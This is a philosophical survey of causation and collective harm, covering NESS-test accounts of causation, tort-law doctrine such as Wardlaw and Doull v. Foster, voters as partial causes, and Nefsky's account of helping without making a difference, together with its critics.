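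Requiring a causal chain from the act to the harm rules out acts that would have caused the harm if something else hadn't caused it first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw caused her rock to hit the bottle, which caused the bottle to shatter. Billy's rock would have hit the bottle but never did, so no chain runs from his throw to the shattering. Likewise, no chain runs from Paula's poison to Victoria's death.

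Tracing causation through a chain can also count something as a cause when it is not one. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and it misses her. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking was enough to save her. Linking these steps implies that the boulder caused her survival. Few people would accept that, and the natural objection is that she would have survived without a boulder too.

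Beckers responds by adding a second condition. In the version he first worked out with Joost Vennekens, an act is a cause if it passes the NESS test in the actual case and at least one alternative to it would have failed the test. The boulder no longer counts, because the absence of a boulder would also have been enough for the hiker to survive. Each of the seven factories still counts. If factory 1 had kept its valve shut, the river would have been poisoned anyway, but the shut valve would not have been a necessary part of any set that poisoned it. The second condition is weaker than a requirement to make a difference, because the harm may be the same in the alternative as long as the alternative act would have had no part in it.

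This version gives the wrong result when someone else is ready to cause the harm if the agent does not. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots and kills his victim, while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Holding his fire would have caused the supervisor to shoot, which would have caused the death. Shooting passes the NESS test, but so does holding fire, which was the trainee's only alternative. This version therefore implies that the trainee did not cause the death, even though he shot and killed the victim.

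To avoid this, Beckers compares the routes by which each act leads to the outcome. In his revised definition, an act is a cause if it passes the NESS test along some route and at least one alternative would not have passed it along that route or any part of it. The trainee's shot is now a cause, because shooting leads to the death directly, whereas holding fire leads to it only through the supervisor. The definition also gives the right answer when the trainee holds his fire and the supervisor shoots. Holding fire then passes the test by way of the supervisor, but shooting would have passed it along the direct route, which counts as part of the route through the supervisor. So holding fire is not a cause of the death.

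That is an attractive result for George, the chemist with the unscrupulous rival. He would be a cause of the weapons research if he took the job, but he would not be a cause of his rival's research if he turned it down. However, the second half of the result depends on how much detail the model includes, even when the killing itself is the same. If the model also includes the trainee's bullet striking the victim, shooting no longer leads directly to the death. It leads there through a step that is not on the supervisor's route, so the trainee who holds his fire becomes a cause again.

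Halpern's version has trouble with the same story. Beckers points out that when the trainee does not fire and the supervisor does, the supervisor's shot is not a cause under Halpern's strengthened test, even though the victim would have lived without it. The arrangement between the two assassins guarantees that one will fire, so in Halpern's terms the arrangement is already sufficient for the victim's death.

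*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) distinguishes six notions of causal sufficiency and two of necessity, and combines them into twelve definitions of a cause. Beckers prefers one of the twelve, partly because it handles the standard examples best. Halpern was right to ask what "sufficient" means, since there are so many candidates. The choice hardly matters for the seven factories, because nearly all the disputes are about pre-emption and replacement, where the answer depends on what happens between the act and the harm.

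### Material contributions and causal sets

British judges dealt with harms of this kind long before Wright's article. In Wardlaw v. Bonnington Castings (1956), a worker contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, by inhaling silica dust. His employer was at fault for only some of the dust. As West recounts in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the worker could not satisfy the but-for test but won in the House of Lords because the dust for which the employer was at fault had made a "material contribution" to the disease.

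West thinks the result is fair but the reasoning is poor. To decide whether the dust was a cause, a judge is told only that it must have contributed, which restates the question, so he will probably fall back on intuition. Under the NESS test, he would instead find that the employer's dust contributed if, together with some of the other dust that the worker actually inhaled, it was enough to produce the disease, and that other dust was not enough without it.

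Turton (2014), in *Using NESS to overcome the confusion*, also argues that the test would resolve the debate over Wardlaw, provided that lawyers define the damage clearly. The definition can change the answer because, if more dust makes the disease steadily worse, the employer's share may be a but-for cause of the extra severity, even if the worker would have had the disease in some form anyway. In an email to other legal scholars, *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (2011), Wright suggested that "material contribution" and its American counterpart, "substantial factor", were both attempts by judges to describe a causal contribution that is more than trivial but need not pass the but-for test. He does not object to that aim, but he complains that neither phrase explains what a contribution is.

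The American phrase "substantial factor" came from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. The first two used it so broadly that it became confused with the ordinary but-for test. The Third Restatement, whose volume on physical harm dates from 2010, abandoned the phrase. It makes the but-for test the general rule, with an exception for harms that have more than one sufficient cause. It also introduces the causal set, a group of conditions each necessary for the harm, and allows for competing sets. This comes close to Wright's idea, depending on how a court reads it.

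The highest court in Massachusetts read the test narrowly in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). Laura Doull saw a nurse practitioner three times in the spring of 2011 because she was short of breath. The nurse attributed her symptoms to asthma and allergies, but Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she died of the resulting disease in 2015. A jury found that the nurse had been negligent in failing to diagnose the clots but that this had not caused the death. An expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that an earlier diagnosis would not have helped. Doull's family appealed, arguing that because there were several possible causes, the judge should have told the jury to ask whether the negligence was a substantial contributing factor.

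The court disagreed and abandoned the substantial factor test in most cases. It pointed out that a harm can have many but-for causes, so having several causes is no reason to abandon the but-for test. Where two causes would each have been enough, the court said, judges should tell jurors about two careless campers whose fires merge and destroy a lodge, and explain that both fires are causes. Two of the five justices agreed that the family should lose but wanted to keep the old test for cases with multiple causes, because they feared that people with good claims would otherwise suffer.

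The new instruction does not cover the seven factories, because it applies to causes "each of which is sufficient without the other", and one unit of pollution is not sufficient without the others. Causal sets don't help either, because the court treated them as an optional way of thinking about the problem and held that they leave the but-for standard unchanged. The court also quoted the US Supreme Court's remark in Paroline v. United States that conduct neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome cannot strictly be its cause, and each factory's conduct is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

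The seven factories might still be liable under a different rule. The court kept the substantial factor test for asbestos and other toxic substances, at least until a suitable case comes before it. Its reason was that usually nobody can prove which exposures were necessary for an illness. That reason doesn't apply to the factories, because we already know that no single discharge was necessary.

Twenty years earlier, Wright had argued in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that a test like this, which accepts only necessary causes and independently sufficient ones, gives the wrong answer about the twenty-six mills. The Massachusetts court described cases of multiple sufficient causes as exceedingly rare, but Wright thought that causes which are neither necessary nor independently sufficient were more common than people realise. One of his examples was Anderson, a 1920 Minnesota railway case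 that the Massachusetts court cited as its classic instance of merging fires. According to Wright, the owner in Anderson had to prove only that the railway's fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage, not that it would have been enough by itself. Under the Massachusetts instruction, he would have had to prove that the fire was either necessary for the damage or enough by itself to cause it.

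The court listed Wright's article among the scholarly criticisms of the substantial factor test but did not adopt his replacement. Wright admits that nobody can expect jurors, or even judges, to work through the NESS analysis in its technical form. But he writes in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) that courts increasingly accept the analysis once they know about it. In Massachusetts, the jury instruction on causation in *Premises Liability* (2024) still follows the but-for rule from Doull.

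## Voters and other participants as partial causes

A landslide election resembles the river with seven factories on it. Suppose one candidate beats another by 6,000 votes to 3,999. No single supporter made a difference, since he would still have won without that person's vote. But any one supporter's vote, together with 3,999 of the others, was enough to beat his rival, and without it those 3,999 would only have tied. Each vote he received was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set.

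The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1999), in *Why Citizens Should Vote*, used Mackie's INUS condition to argue that people have a reason to vote. Economists usually look for that reason in the chance of casting the deciding vote, which is tiny. Ridge (2021), in *Voting for Less than the Best*, cites an estimate of about one in 60 million for the average American in the 2008 presidential election, and adds that responsible voters must first spend time studying the candidates. Goldman thought that a voter could help to elect somebody without being decisive. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, retell his example of ten friends who push a car out of a snowbank when three would have been enough. The driver has reason to thank all ten, because each push had some influence on the car.

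Unlike the friends, voters do not all push the same way, so Goldman compares votes to physical forces. A vote for the winner pushes towards his victory and a vote for a rival pushes against it, so only the votes for the winner are causes of his victory. If the winner was the better candidate, the people who voted for him for the right reasons earn some moral credit, and if he was the worse one, they may deserve blame. Goldman does not say how to divide the credit when there are more contributors than the outcome needed. He thinks citizens should inform themselves before voting, and doubts that someone who knows nothing about the candidates and has no time left to learn has any duty to vote.

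One might object that the late votes in a landslide are like a fire that reaches a house after it has burned down. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought who holds a similar view, accepts this and counts only the votes that first made up a majority as causes. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord 2014) explains that 4,000 of the winner's 6,000 votes were enough to settle the election above, so on Tuck's view each of the winner's supporters has a two in three chance of having been a cause. Goldman replies that elections conventionally ignore the order of the votes. When the US Senate calls the roll, for instance, it does not officially register any vote until everyone has answered, even if the result was clear earlier. He concludes that all 6,000 supporters were causes.

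### Abstainers and hopeless candidates

Someone who stays at home pushes in neither direction, so Goldman does not count her as a cause of anyone's victory. But she could have pushed against the winner, and if he was the worse candidate, she may deserve some blame for not doing so. This gives Goldman an argument for voting that applies whoever wins. People who vote for the better candidate earn credit that abstainers don't if he wins, and avoid blame that abstainers may incur if he loses.

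The philosopher Carolina Sartorio doubts that each vote is a cause just because the votes together are a cause. A pile of books can weigh more than five pounds even if no single book does. Ridge reports her example of a person whose failure to clap makes somebody think she is rude. Clapping takes two hands, and it would be a mistake to say that her failure to move her left hand caused the bad impression. Sartorio suggests that people can instead be responsible through the group. Each abstainer knowingly forms part of a joint failure to vote, so she is partly responsible for that failure, which let the worse candidate win. This leads to Goldman's advice without relying on his claim about causes.

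Ridge uses Sartorio's version to ask whether people who vote for a hopeless candidate throw their votes away. Suppose Horrible wins with 10 million votes, Acceptable gets 9 million, and Great, who never had a chance, gets 2 million. Horrible would have lost if all of Great's supporters had switched to Acceptable, or if all of Acceptable's supporters had switched to Great. So it is not obvious why Great's supporters, the smaller group, should take more of the blame.

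Ridge answers that each group's blame is divided equally among its members. A Great voter bears one two-millionth of her group's blame and an Acceptable voter one nine-millionth of his, so she is four and a half times as much to blame. Ridge says eight or nine times, which fits only his alternative method of dividing by the number who needed to switch. He then adds 14 million people who stayed at home, and divides the blame for failing to elect each candidate among everyone who supported neither that candidate nor Horrible.

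| What the person did | Number of people | Share of blame for not electing Acceptable | Share of blame for not electing Great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for Acceptable | 9 million | None | 1 in 23 million |
| Voted for Great | 2 million | 1 in 16 million | None |
| Stayed at home | 14 million | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 23 million |

The abstainers are the most to blame of the three groups, which Ridge thinks is right. But the case against voting for Great is now much weaker, because her supporters bear less than one and a half times as much blame as Acceptable's. They may also have good reasons to vote for her, such as showing the main parties that many voters reject their values. The whole argument depends on dividing the blame among a group's members. If every member were fully to blame for what the group failed to prevent, Great's supporters and Acceptable's would be equally to blame.

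### The voter who leaves town

Brennan and Sayre-McCord think that Goldman and Tuck give voters bad advice. They imagine an election in which it matters a great deal that the better candidate wins, and 60 per cent of voters will probably support her. One of her supporters could do some modest good for the community, but only if he is out of town on polling day. If he stays and votes, he will very probably be one of the causes of an excellent result. Yet it seems clear that he should go, because she will almost certainly win without him and nobody else will do the modest good.

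The same problem arises for seven coastguards with two boats. The large boat needs a crew of six and can save 140 people from a sinking ship, while the small one needs only one coastguard and can save one person elsewhere. The seventh coastguard should obviously take the small boat. But if she wants as much credit as possible for saving lives, she has reason to join the large one. Even if its crew of seven shared the credit equally, she would get credit for saving twenty lives, rather than one if she went alone. Parfit's rescuer, who could save K's arm while somebody else saved J's life, would make the same mistake if he went to J to get the credit.

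These cases show that wanting to be a cause is a poor guide to where help is needed. They don't show that the seventh coastguard would have no part in the large rescue if she joined it. Goldman and Tuck could accept that wanting to be a cause is a poor guide and say that being a cause is one consideration among several. Brennan and Sayre-McCord note that Tuck does allow that being the only person able to do something can be a good reason to do it. But then being a cause must count for something in itself, and in the coastguards' case it is hard to see that it does.

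Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree with Goldman that people can be to blame for votes that changed nothing. A German who voted for Hitler in July 1932 could not excuse herself by saying that he would have done just as well without her vote. They trace her guilt to her admiration for him, her public expression of it, her decision to put her own efforts behind him, and the risk that her vote would help him win. All of this would have been true even if he had lost. Goldman can accept all of this, but if it explains most of what seems wrong with her vote, it leaves less for partial causation to explain.

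They also question Goldman's suggestion that his argument explains why so many people vote. Someone who comes to believe she will share responsibility for the result may worry more about backing the wrong candidate and decide not to vote. The people most likely to vote would then include opinionated people, not only well-informed ones.

### Later defences

Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, defends the causal part of Goldman's view by combining Parfit's idea that people can harm or benefit others together with Wright's NESS test. In one of Parfit's examples, a hundred people are trapped in a well that is slowly filling with water. A lift will raise them if four people stand on a platform, and five jump on. It would be odd to praise four rescuers for saving the hundred but deny any credit to five. On the NESS test, each of the five was a cause, just as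 each of the seven factories was. Nick draws the same conclusion about voters, but holds that their moral responsibility also depends on whether they acted voluntarily and had some idea of what might follow.

Nick disagrees with Goldman about people who don't vote. Suppose a town has twenty electors, of whom eight vote for the winner, five vote for his rival and seven stay at home. The winner's eight votes do not guarantee his victory, because the other twelve people could all have voted for his rival. But if five of those twelve stay at home, the rival can get at most seven votes. The eight votes and any five of the abstentions are therefore a sufficient set, and each of the five is needed, because with only four abstentions the rival could have tied. So each abstention was a cause of the victory. Nick considers it an advantage of the account that it counts non-voters as causes whenever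 there were enough of them to change the result. However, the same arithmetic applies to votes for a hopeless third candidate, which the runner-up also did not get, yet Nick exempts everyone who voted against the winner.

Nick follows Goldman in treating votes as simultaneous, but admits that real elections are not always like this. In 2000, American television networks announced during the count that Al Gore had won Florida, then that George W. Bush had, and then withdrew that announcement too. If an election ended once someone reached a majority, the later votes would not be causes of the result. Nick accepts this but denies that it excuses the late voters, because they couldn't have known that officials would count their votes too late to matter, and because a larger majority may embolden a bad winner.

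Mladenović and Vasić defend Goldman's advice to learn about the candidates and then vote, rather than his account of causation. They add a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. This rises to 68 per cent with five voters and close to 100 per cent with 250. Each informed voter therefore makes the group a little more likely to choose well, and Mladenović and Vasić take this to support Goldman's advice.

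But the improvement soon becomes negligible. The philosopher Jason Brennan calculates that even if voting costs a dollar and the right choice is worth ten trillion dollars more than the wrong one, the 100,003rd voter's contribution is worth less than the dollar she spends. Mladenović and Vasić reply that an electorate needs more voters when some are badly informed or when there are many candidates, and that in any case each additional voter can still earn moral credit. The point about moral credit relies on Goldman's original claim that being a partial cause is worth something even when it makes no difference to the outcome, and no longer on the theorem.

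They also answer the voter who leaves town by saying that if his vote is too unlikely to matter, so is everybody else's, and his reasoning excuses the whole electorate. But he is deciding what to do given that the others will vote. If many of them were also planning to leave, his vote would be more likely to decide the result, and he would have more reason to stay. The answer doesn't help with the coastguards either, since the large boat will have a full crew whatever the seventh coastguard does.

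### Doing one's part

Outside elections, there is often no official count of who contributed. The philosopher Christopher Kutz proposed in *Complicity* (2000) that people take part in what a group does by acting with a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do their part in a shared project. A child who fills a bucket so that her friends can build a sandcastle is taking part, but one who fills it to pour over somebody's head is not. On his view, everyone who takes part can say "we did it" and is to some extent accountable for the results.

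On Kutz's view, people can be accountable for a harm even if they made no difference to it. Suppose two friends are having a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. Kutz thinks the first friend may owe the gardener an apology, because the picnic was hers too. But she has done nothing wrong, and as Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a further step is needed to get from this kind of accountability to a reason not to take part. Kutz's defender can reply that the friend did not expect any damage, whereas someone who joins a harmful project knows what it will lead to.

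A more obvious limitation of Kutz's view is that many harms involve no shared project. Drivers, for example, do not intend to do their part in warming the planet. Nefsky suggests that the view might still apply to them, because they could drive less, intending to do their part in preventing the harm. Similarly, the donors in the desert could pour in their water as part of a joint effort to relieve the thirst.

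### The superfluity and disconnect problems

Nefsky doubts that this gives a donor a reason to pour. The donor asks why she should give up her pint if it will make no difference, and Kutz's defender answers that she would be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst. But pouring seems to count as doing her part only if it helps to relieve their thirst, and whether it helps is what she was asking. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem, and it affects harmful projects too. If a torturer believes that one turn of the dial does nothing to the victim, and turns it only to earn fifty dollars, it is hard to say that she intends to do her part in torturing him.

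Kutz sometimes uses a broader idea of doing one's part, under which an act can count because it expresses support for the group. A donor could then take part by pouring in her pint even if the water were useless. But she could express her support just as well by wearing a T-shirt with a friendly slogan, and keep her water. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem, because the reason is no longer connected to the kind of act that would relieve the thirst if enough people did it.

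Nefsky raises the same dilemma for the philosopher Garrett Cullity's fairness-based view, which holds that people who together ought to achieve something should each do their fair share. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill, one of whom, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. It makes little sense to tell Small that pushing is his fair share of the work. Perhaps it is unfair for him to rest while the others strain, just as it may be unfair for one donor to keep her water when the others have given theirs away. But the donor could remove that inequality by pouring her pint onto the sand.

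None of this counts against Kutz's verdict on the picnic, which is about who should apologise afterwards. The dilemma arises when someone has not yet acted and wants to know why she should contribute.

Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, tried to answer Nefsky by removing the requirement of an intention. Their principle says that people have a reason to do what makes them participants in a group that benefits others, and a reason not to do what makes them participants in a group that harms others. Someone participates in a group that causes an outcome if her act adds to an underlying dimension, and that dimension causes the outcome because enough other people also add to it.

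On this view, a driver participates in causing climate change, whatever her intentions, because her exhaust adds greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. The torturer who wants only her fifty dollars also participates, because she has raised the current. A donor participates by adding water to the cart, and she doesn't first have to show that the water will help.

Nefsky agrees that this definition avoids the original superfluity problem, but thinks the problem returns in the first part of the principle. She sees no reason to make or avoid an addition to the underlying dimension if it could not possibly help or harm anyone, and she supports this with cases about a vending machine and a canal. She suspects the principle seems plausible for the donors only because people already half believe that a pint does some good.

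Even if participation of this kind did provide a reason, the donor could satisfy it by adding one drop and drinking the rest of her pint. A drop adds to the water in the cart, so it makes her a participant, and Wieland and van Oeveren accepted that participation as they defined it has no degrees. But ten thousand drops would do nothing for the men. It may seem obvious that a larger addition makes someone more of a participant. Nefsky replies that this is true only of some activities. A guest who dances more participates more in a party, but a man who sprawls across two seats at a concert doesn't participate more in the concert. If a pint really is useless, adding one seems more like taking up a second seat. (Voters at least cannot escape in this way, because nobody can cast a ten-thousandth of a vote.)

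Nefsky also changes the story so that a perfectly reliable machine fills any room left in the cart after the donors finish. The men then get all the water they need even if nobody donates. The donors surely have more reason to pour when the men's relief depends on them than when the machine guarantees it. But a pint adds to the water in the cart in both versions, so the principle implies that the reason is equally strong in both.

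Wieland later revised the view. He and van Oeveren had counted even groups that would never form, so a donor who knew nobody else would give still had a reason to give. Nefsky objected that by this reasoning she ought to avoid walking down a quiet street, because people would be crushed if everyone in the city walked down it at once. Wieland now excludes such groups and holds that the reason grows stronger as the group becomes more likely to cause the harm or benefit. He also now bases the reason on what joining a group expresses about the person who joins.

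Nefsky points out that this makes the reason to pour strongest when the machine is certain to fill the cart, which is when pouring seems most pointless. Wieland's revision fits the torturers' case better. Nefsky herself finds it intuitive that the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial, even if 999 others have already turned it and the victim's agony is inevitable. But she groups his case with that of the man who might fire alongside a gunman, not with the donors' problem.

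All these views still need a way to decide who belongs to the group. *Participation and Collective Harm* (2024) proposes a new one and applies it both to views on which taking part in a harmful group is wrong and to the rival view that people should help to bring about better outcomes. Defenders of the rival view have to explain how a pint of water can help the men in the desert if they would be just as thirsty without it.

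## Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, illustrates her explanation with the way people think about their own votes. Writing before that year's American presidential election, she imagines someone voting for Hillary Clinton to get her elected. This voter thinks her ballot does something towards that goal, though she doesn't imagine it breaking a tie. If a friend points out that the result won't depend on one ballot, she may fall back on other reasons, such as showing support or doing her duty as a citizen. Nefsky believes the voter's original reason was right, because her vote could help Clinton to win even if Clinton would have won without it.

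Such a vote is plausibly part of what causes the victory. But Nefsky does not think that every causal contribution helps, because a person can be among the causes of a result and still be doing something pointless. She therefore places helping between causing and making a difference. Every act that makes a difference to an outcome helps to bring it about, and every act that helps is part of the cause, but an act can be part of the cause without helping, and can help without making a difference.

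Nefsky worked out a first version of this account in her doctoral dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*. Critics usually discuss the version in her article *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), whose central definition Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, quotes. Suppose that an act of some type could be part of what causes an outcome. The act is non-superfluous, and so could help, if and only if each of these things is possible when the person acts:

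1. The outcome occurs.
2. The outcome does not occur.
3. The outcome does not occur, at least partly because there were not enough acts of that type.

Any donor in the desert story meets these conditions as long as it is not settled whether the others will pour. The men might or might not get relief, and if they don't, a shortage of donated water may be one of the reasons. The conditions can be met even if there is no threshold and no chance that one pint will be decisive.

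Meeting the conditions means only that a pint could help. If just fifty people pour and the men stay in agony, no pint helped to relieve them. But each donor still had a reason to pour, because her pint could have helped. In Nefsky's view, she also made some progress by bringing each man one drop closer to relief. And if the conditions aren't met but she doesn't know it, she can still have a subjective reason to pour, which depends on how things look to her.

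### Superfluous causes

In Nefsky's example of a cause that does not help, a driver adds money to a parking meter that is already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The police see a time later than six on the meter and leave her car alone, so her coins are part of the reason she gets no ticket. As Fanciullo explains, she might still have got one, perhaps for parking too far from the kerb, so the first two conditions hold. But she could not have got a ticket for lack of money in the meter, so the third condition fails and her coins are superfluous.

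The second condition can fail too. In a critique of Nefsky's account, Asker (2023) describes people on a sinking ship scooping out water with buckets. If they are too slow, pumps that never fail will start automatically just in time. Suppose the people finish before the pumps start. Their scooping saved the ship, and each person's buckets could pass the NESS test. But the ship was never going to sink, so on Nefsky's account nobody's scooping helped to save it.

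By the same reasoning, the trainee assassin's shot was superfluous if his supervisor was certain to shoot in his place. This would be a strange claim about who killed the victim, but Nefsky intends the account for outcomes that still depend on what people do.

### Open and closed cases

Nefsky calls a case open if the outcome still depends on what people go on to do, and closed if it is already settled in the relevant respects. Drops of Water is open, so a donor's pint can help. It cannot help in Certain Water, her name for the version in which a machine fills any room left in the cart, because that case is closed.

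Her other pair of cases concerns the climate. In the real world, some serious harm will occur whatever anybody does, but how much depends on future emissions. In an imaginary version, which she admits may make no scientific sense, the worst possible catastrophe is already inevitable and cutting emissions can no longer reduce it. Whether the real case counts as open depends on how one describes the outcome. A driver who stays at home can't help to prevent climate change itself, because it is certain, but can help to prevent some of the further harm that is still avoidable. Asker adds that the outcome should be a change large enough to matter morally.

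Some people think a driver should leave her SUV in the garage even in the imaginary case. Nefsky has no clear intuition that the driver should. If the driver does have a reason to, it must be something other than helping, and Nefsky does not object to adding other kinds of reasons to her account.

Reasons to help also vary in strength. According to Nefsky, how strong they are depends on how serious the outcome is, how large a contribution the act could make, and how unsettled the outcome is, and they are strongest when the outcome is about as likely as not. A donor has less reason to give up her pint if hardly anybody else is likely to pour, or if a reliable rescue party is already on its way.

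A voter's prospects can look much better on this account than on one where only a deciding vote counts. Suppose the better candidate for president has an even chance of winning. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) point out in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that a voter with almost no chance of deciding the election still has a 50 per cent chance of helping to elect that candidate, because she helps whenever the candidate wins.

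This way of counting does not fit easily with the third factor. If nearly all the donors are about to pour, relief is almost certain, so the reason to pour should be weak. But one more pint is then very likely to be part of what relieves the men, and Asker suggests that the reason may be stronger. A reason based on the chance of actually helping would grow as relief became more likely, at least until relief was certain. Nefsky thinks the third factor is plausible but needs further discussion.

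### Machines in place of donors

Fanciullo argues that the conditions hold in cases where pouring is clearly pointless. In the first, One Mechanism, a single machine replaces the other donors and will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. The person with the remaining pint is as confident that the machine will release them as she was in Drops of Water that enough others would pour.

Her pint seems useless. If the machine releases its water, nobody will notice an extra drop, and if it doesn't, one pint shared among ten thousand men will do nothing. Yet the account seems to imply that she has as much reason to pour as she had in the original story, because the men could be relieved, and they could also fail to be relieved for lack of water.

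A defender can reply that the third condition refers to a lack of acts, and that machines do not act. If the machine stays shut, the men suffer because of a mechanical event, not because too few people poured. The condition is not met, so the account does not imply that anyone should pour.

Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 machines, each holding one pint and each as likely to release it as the corresponding donor was to pour in Drops of Water. The reply now implies that the one human donor has no reason to pour, although she would be adding the same pint to the same cart with the same odds of success. Fanciullo admits that her reason seems somewhat weaker to him than in the original story, but he doesn't think it disappears. He notes that with smaller numbers it clearly wouldn't matter whether a person or a machine held the other water. If two sufferers each need slightly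 more than half a pint, and only two pints are available, the person holding one pint needs to know how likely the other pint is to arrive, not whether a machine is holding it.

In his third case, Raised Stakes, everybody else on Earth is in the desert and will die without enough water. Between them, the donor and the machines hold an extra pint for each extra person. The reply still implies that the donor has no reason to pour, even though everyone else's survival depends on whether the cart gets enough water.

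A defender could insist that the difference between acts and mechanical events is this important, but few people will want to accept that after Raised Stakes. It seems better to drop the restriction to acts. The defender could then ask whether relief might fail for lack of contributions of roughly the donor's size, whatever their source. On this version, the donor has a reason to pour when there are thousands of separate machines, including in Raised Stakes, but not in One Mechanism, because relief there depends on a single enormous release of water and hers is the only small contribution available.

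These verdicts seem right, but they are awkward for Nefsky. If one pint never makes a difference, it is unclear why it should matter whether the other 9,999 arrive separately or all at once. The obvious explanation is that separate machines could produce almost any total, including one at which another pint might matter, whereas the single machine produces either far too little or plenty. But that explanation appeals to the chance of making a difference, which Nefsky's account was supposed to avoid.

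Fanciullo also has an argument for readers who think that machines and people do differ. In his example, the other donors don't intend to give, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may well fall and spill their water into the cart. He thinks that spilling the water is still an act, though an unintentional one, so Nefsky's conditions hold. The case seems to him much more like the one with 9,999 machines than like Drops of Water, which suggests that what matters is whether the others intend to contribute. Nefsky could require intentional acts, but she would then have to explain why other people's intentions affect whether a pint is useful. Fanciullo accepts that his argument appeals to intuition and is not conclusive. It has little force for anyone who thinks that the donor should pour in all three cases.

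### Nefsky's standards applied to her own account

In a critique published in *Philosophical Studies*, Asker turns Nefsky's complaints about other theories into three conditions for a general solution.

| Condition | What a solution must do | Nefsky's complaint about other theories |
|---|---|---|
| Weightiness | Find a reason that a minor pleasure or convenience does not easily outweigh | A tiny chance of doing harm may matter less than the fun of a drive |
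| Generalizability | Find such a reason in every case of the relevant kind | Some cases may have no threshold for anybody to cross |
| Connectedness | Find a reason for the specific sort of act that could together bring about the outcome | Someone can express support with a T-shirt and keep her water |

Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails these conditions, but not that the conditions are correct. The problem with the first two comes from the factors that determine how strong a reason is. Suppose somebody refuses to buy a chicken in order to help close down factory farms. A law could close the farms whatever shoppers do. For shoppers to close them, a great many would have to stop buying in time, and the producers would also have to fail to find new markets or cheaper methods. One refusal therefore has a small chance of making a small contribution to a possible benefit. That looks just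 as weak a reason as the tiny chance of making a difference that Nefsky criticised.

A defender might say that making progress towards an important outcome always provides a strong reason, however unlikely success is. Asker replies that Kagan's side could say the same about having any chance of making a difference, and it is hard to see why only one side should be allowed to. The defender cannot appeal to ignorance either, because somebody who knows nothing about the meat industry cannot acquire a strong reason to refuse meat just by avoiding the evidence that her refusal will achieve little.

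Asker concedes that the helping account applies more widely than Kagan's if some cases have no threshold. The helping account may also give people weighty reasons to help in simple cases like Drops of Water, where the donors' water is the main thing that can relieve the men. Even in complicated cases, other causes do not always reduce an individual's contribution. For instance, a policy that encourages people to eat less meat makes it more likely that enough of them will.

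Nefsky's work on obligations suggests another reply to the charge that the reasons are too weak. She argues that people in such cases have an imperfect obligation, a duty to avoid the harmful kind of act enough of the time. A driver with this duty has to keep her emissions low over the years, but she doesn't need a strong excuse for each trip. Nefsky can therefore say that Ms. Lavish acts wrongly by driving and flying for pleasure so often, while Ms. Green may drive to the woods once in a while, even if she could take a two-hour bus ride instead.

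If that is right, it may not matter that the pleasure of one drive can outweigh the reason against it. Asker's first condition applies to single choices, and perhaps it requires too much of each one. But Nefsky would still need to explain how reasons so easily outweighed on each particular Sunday add up to a duty that Lavish can break, and her argument for imperfect obligations doesn't settle how much driving is too much.

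Asker's third condition raises a problem about what counts as an act of the same type. If the type is pouring in exactly a pint, pouring in nine tenths of a pint is a different type of act, and there are as many types as there are amounts of water. If the type is simply pouring in water, a donor who adds one drop and drinks the rest has done an act of the recommended type. Nefsky had raised much the same objection to the participation view.

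Nefsky says that a theory can allow a reason to add even a single molecule, provided that the reason to add a pint is substantially stronger. Her second factor, the size of the contribution, seems to meet this condition. Asker agrees that this factor does much to solve the problem, but maintains that a stronger reason to give a pint is not a reason specifically to give a pint. This seems a small fault, since it would be odd to reject an explanation of why people should give water on the grounds that it also supports giving a little.

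Size can be misleading, however, as one of Nefsky's own examples shows. Three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill, another a ten-dollar bill and the third only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars with or without the quarter, so Nefsky treats the quarter as plainly useless. But the hikers could go hungry because nobody put enough money in the machine. If the relevant type of act is putting money in, adding the quarter meets Nefsky's conditions for being able to help.

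The third walker's reason to give also does not grow steadily with how much she gives. Nye and colleagues observe that she has little or no reason to add one, two or three quarters, but a very strong reason to add four, because that would bring the total to sixteen dollars and buy another bar.

### Two shifts and one organiser

Nye and colleagues agree with Nefsky that the strongest reasons to join a collective effort come from the help one might give. But they think the strength of these reasons should be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits, which depend on how much good it might do and how likely it is to do it. They focus particularly on people who must choose between good causes. Suppose a volunteer can work for a candidate for governor who has a commanding lead and plenty of helpers, or for a local candidate in a close race. She should choose the local race, even though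 the governor could do more good. Nefsky's third factor can explain this, because the outcome of the local race is more open.

It doesn't help with another of their cases. A worker who wants to organise a union can join either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers, and three people there will come forward if and only if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50 per cent chance. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has a 50 per cent chance of persuading three colleagues to join her.

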